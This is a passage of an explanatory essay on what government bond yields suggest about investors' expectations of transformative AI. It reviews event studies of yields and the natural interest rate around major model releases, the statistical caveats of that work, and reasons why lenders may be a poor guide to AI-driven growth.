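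### Bond prices around model releases

A more direct test is to see how yields respond to AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If a release makes investors expect faster growth, the simple model predicts higher yields. Yields fell instead, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later.

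Some releases disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted the release dates by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier (17 dates) or later (13 dates). Yields fell mainly around those 17 dates, so good news about AI coincided with lower rates.

To see whether this could be luck, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after allowing for the number of bonds they tested, chance alone would produce results this extreme about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.039). With 30 days on each side, the p-value was 0.132. A second method, which slides the yields forwards and backwards against the release dates, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the two windows. The pattern is suggestive, but it could still be a coincidence.

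The simplest reading of the falls is hard to believe. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless plenty, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. Investors would have had to either become much more pessimistic about growth during three years of rapid progress, or start that period with a very high fear of extinction.

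Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes large, and discuss explanations in which expected growth rises while yields fall. AI's gains may go to people who own shares, leaving typical bond buyers expecting to be poorer. Wealthy owners may put much of what they gain into safe bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. That would make sense if closed models concentrate the gains among a few owners and open ones spread them more widely.

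Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, apply a similar method to the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate once temporary disturbances have passed. Estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up its changes in the three days around each AI release and found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Federal budget news accounted for roughly a fifth of the increase since 2020 and central bank news for none of it, and they describe the rise as a puzzle.

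Their method misses anything investors learn on other days. A lender may learn more from a company's announcement that it will double its spending on data centres than from a new chatbot. The events in both studies also end in 2025, before the mathematical breakthroughs and the evidence of faster AI research at Anthropic.

### Why lenders may be a poor guide

Growth and interest rates are linked in ordinary times. Chow and colleagues find that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-protected bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. But they have only a few decades of overlapping data, from economies whose long-run growth varied by a few percentage points at most. Applying their result to growth of 30 percent means extrapolating far beyond what they observed.

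In the model, growth raises the interest rate, but uncertainty about consumption growth lowers it by γ²V/2, where V is the variance of growth. With γ at 1 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the reduction is two percentage points. If the accounting student thinks AI might make her rich but might also leave her without a profession, she has a strong reason to save, and many people saving for the same reason would push rates down.

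Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, citing the economist Philip Trammell's work on new goods. Someone with ten times as much food and furniture gets little from another dollar. But if AI invents an expensive treatment that adds thirty healthy years, another dollar could be worth a great deal, and people would save for it. Growth might also leave interest rates unchanged if people care mainly about having more than their neighbours. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

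Markets can also fail to anticipate events. Danzig cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who found no significant fall in bond prices in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Investors had known for decades that a European war was possible and would be terrible for them, but they couldn't tell when it would start, so they priced bonds much as usual until shortly before it did. An investor who expects AGI soon has a similar problem with timing. She can bet on rising yields and profit once other lenders agree with her, but she may run out of money if that takes five years.

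Bond yields therefore deserve about as much weight as the view of one good forecaster who has never been tested on this question. They are evidence against a boom within ten years being nearly certain, but little evidence for or against a one-in-five chance of one.

Higher real yields also affect long plans, whatever caused them. A dollar of revenue due in thirty years was worth 54 cents at July 2025's real yield of 2.06 percent, and is worth 42 cents at 2.95 percent. To make up the difference, a company building a power station has to raise its prices, find cheaper financing or expect much more demand, and it has to do so before anyone knows whether AI will provide that demand.
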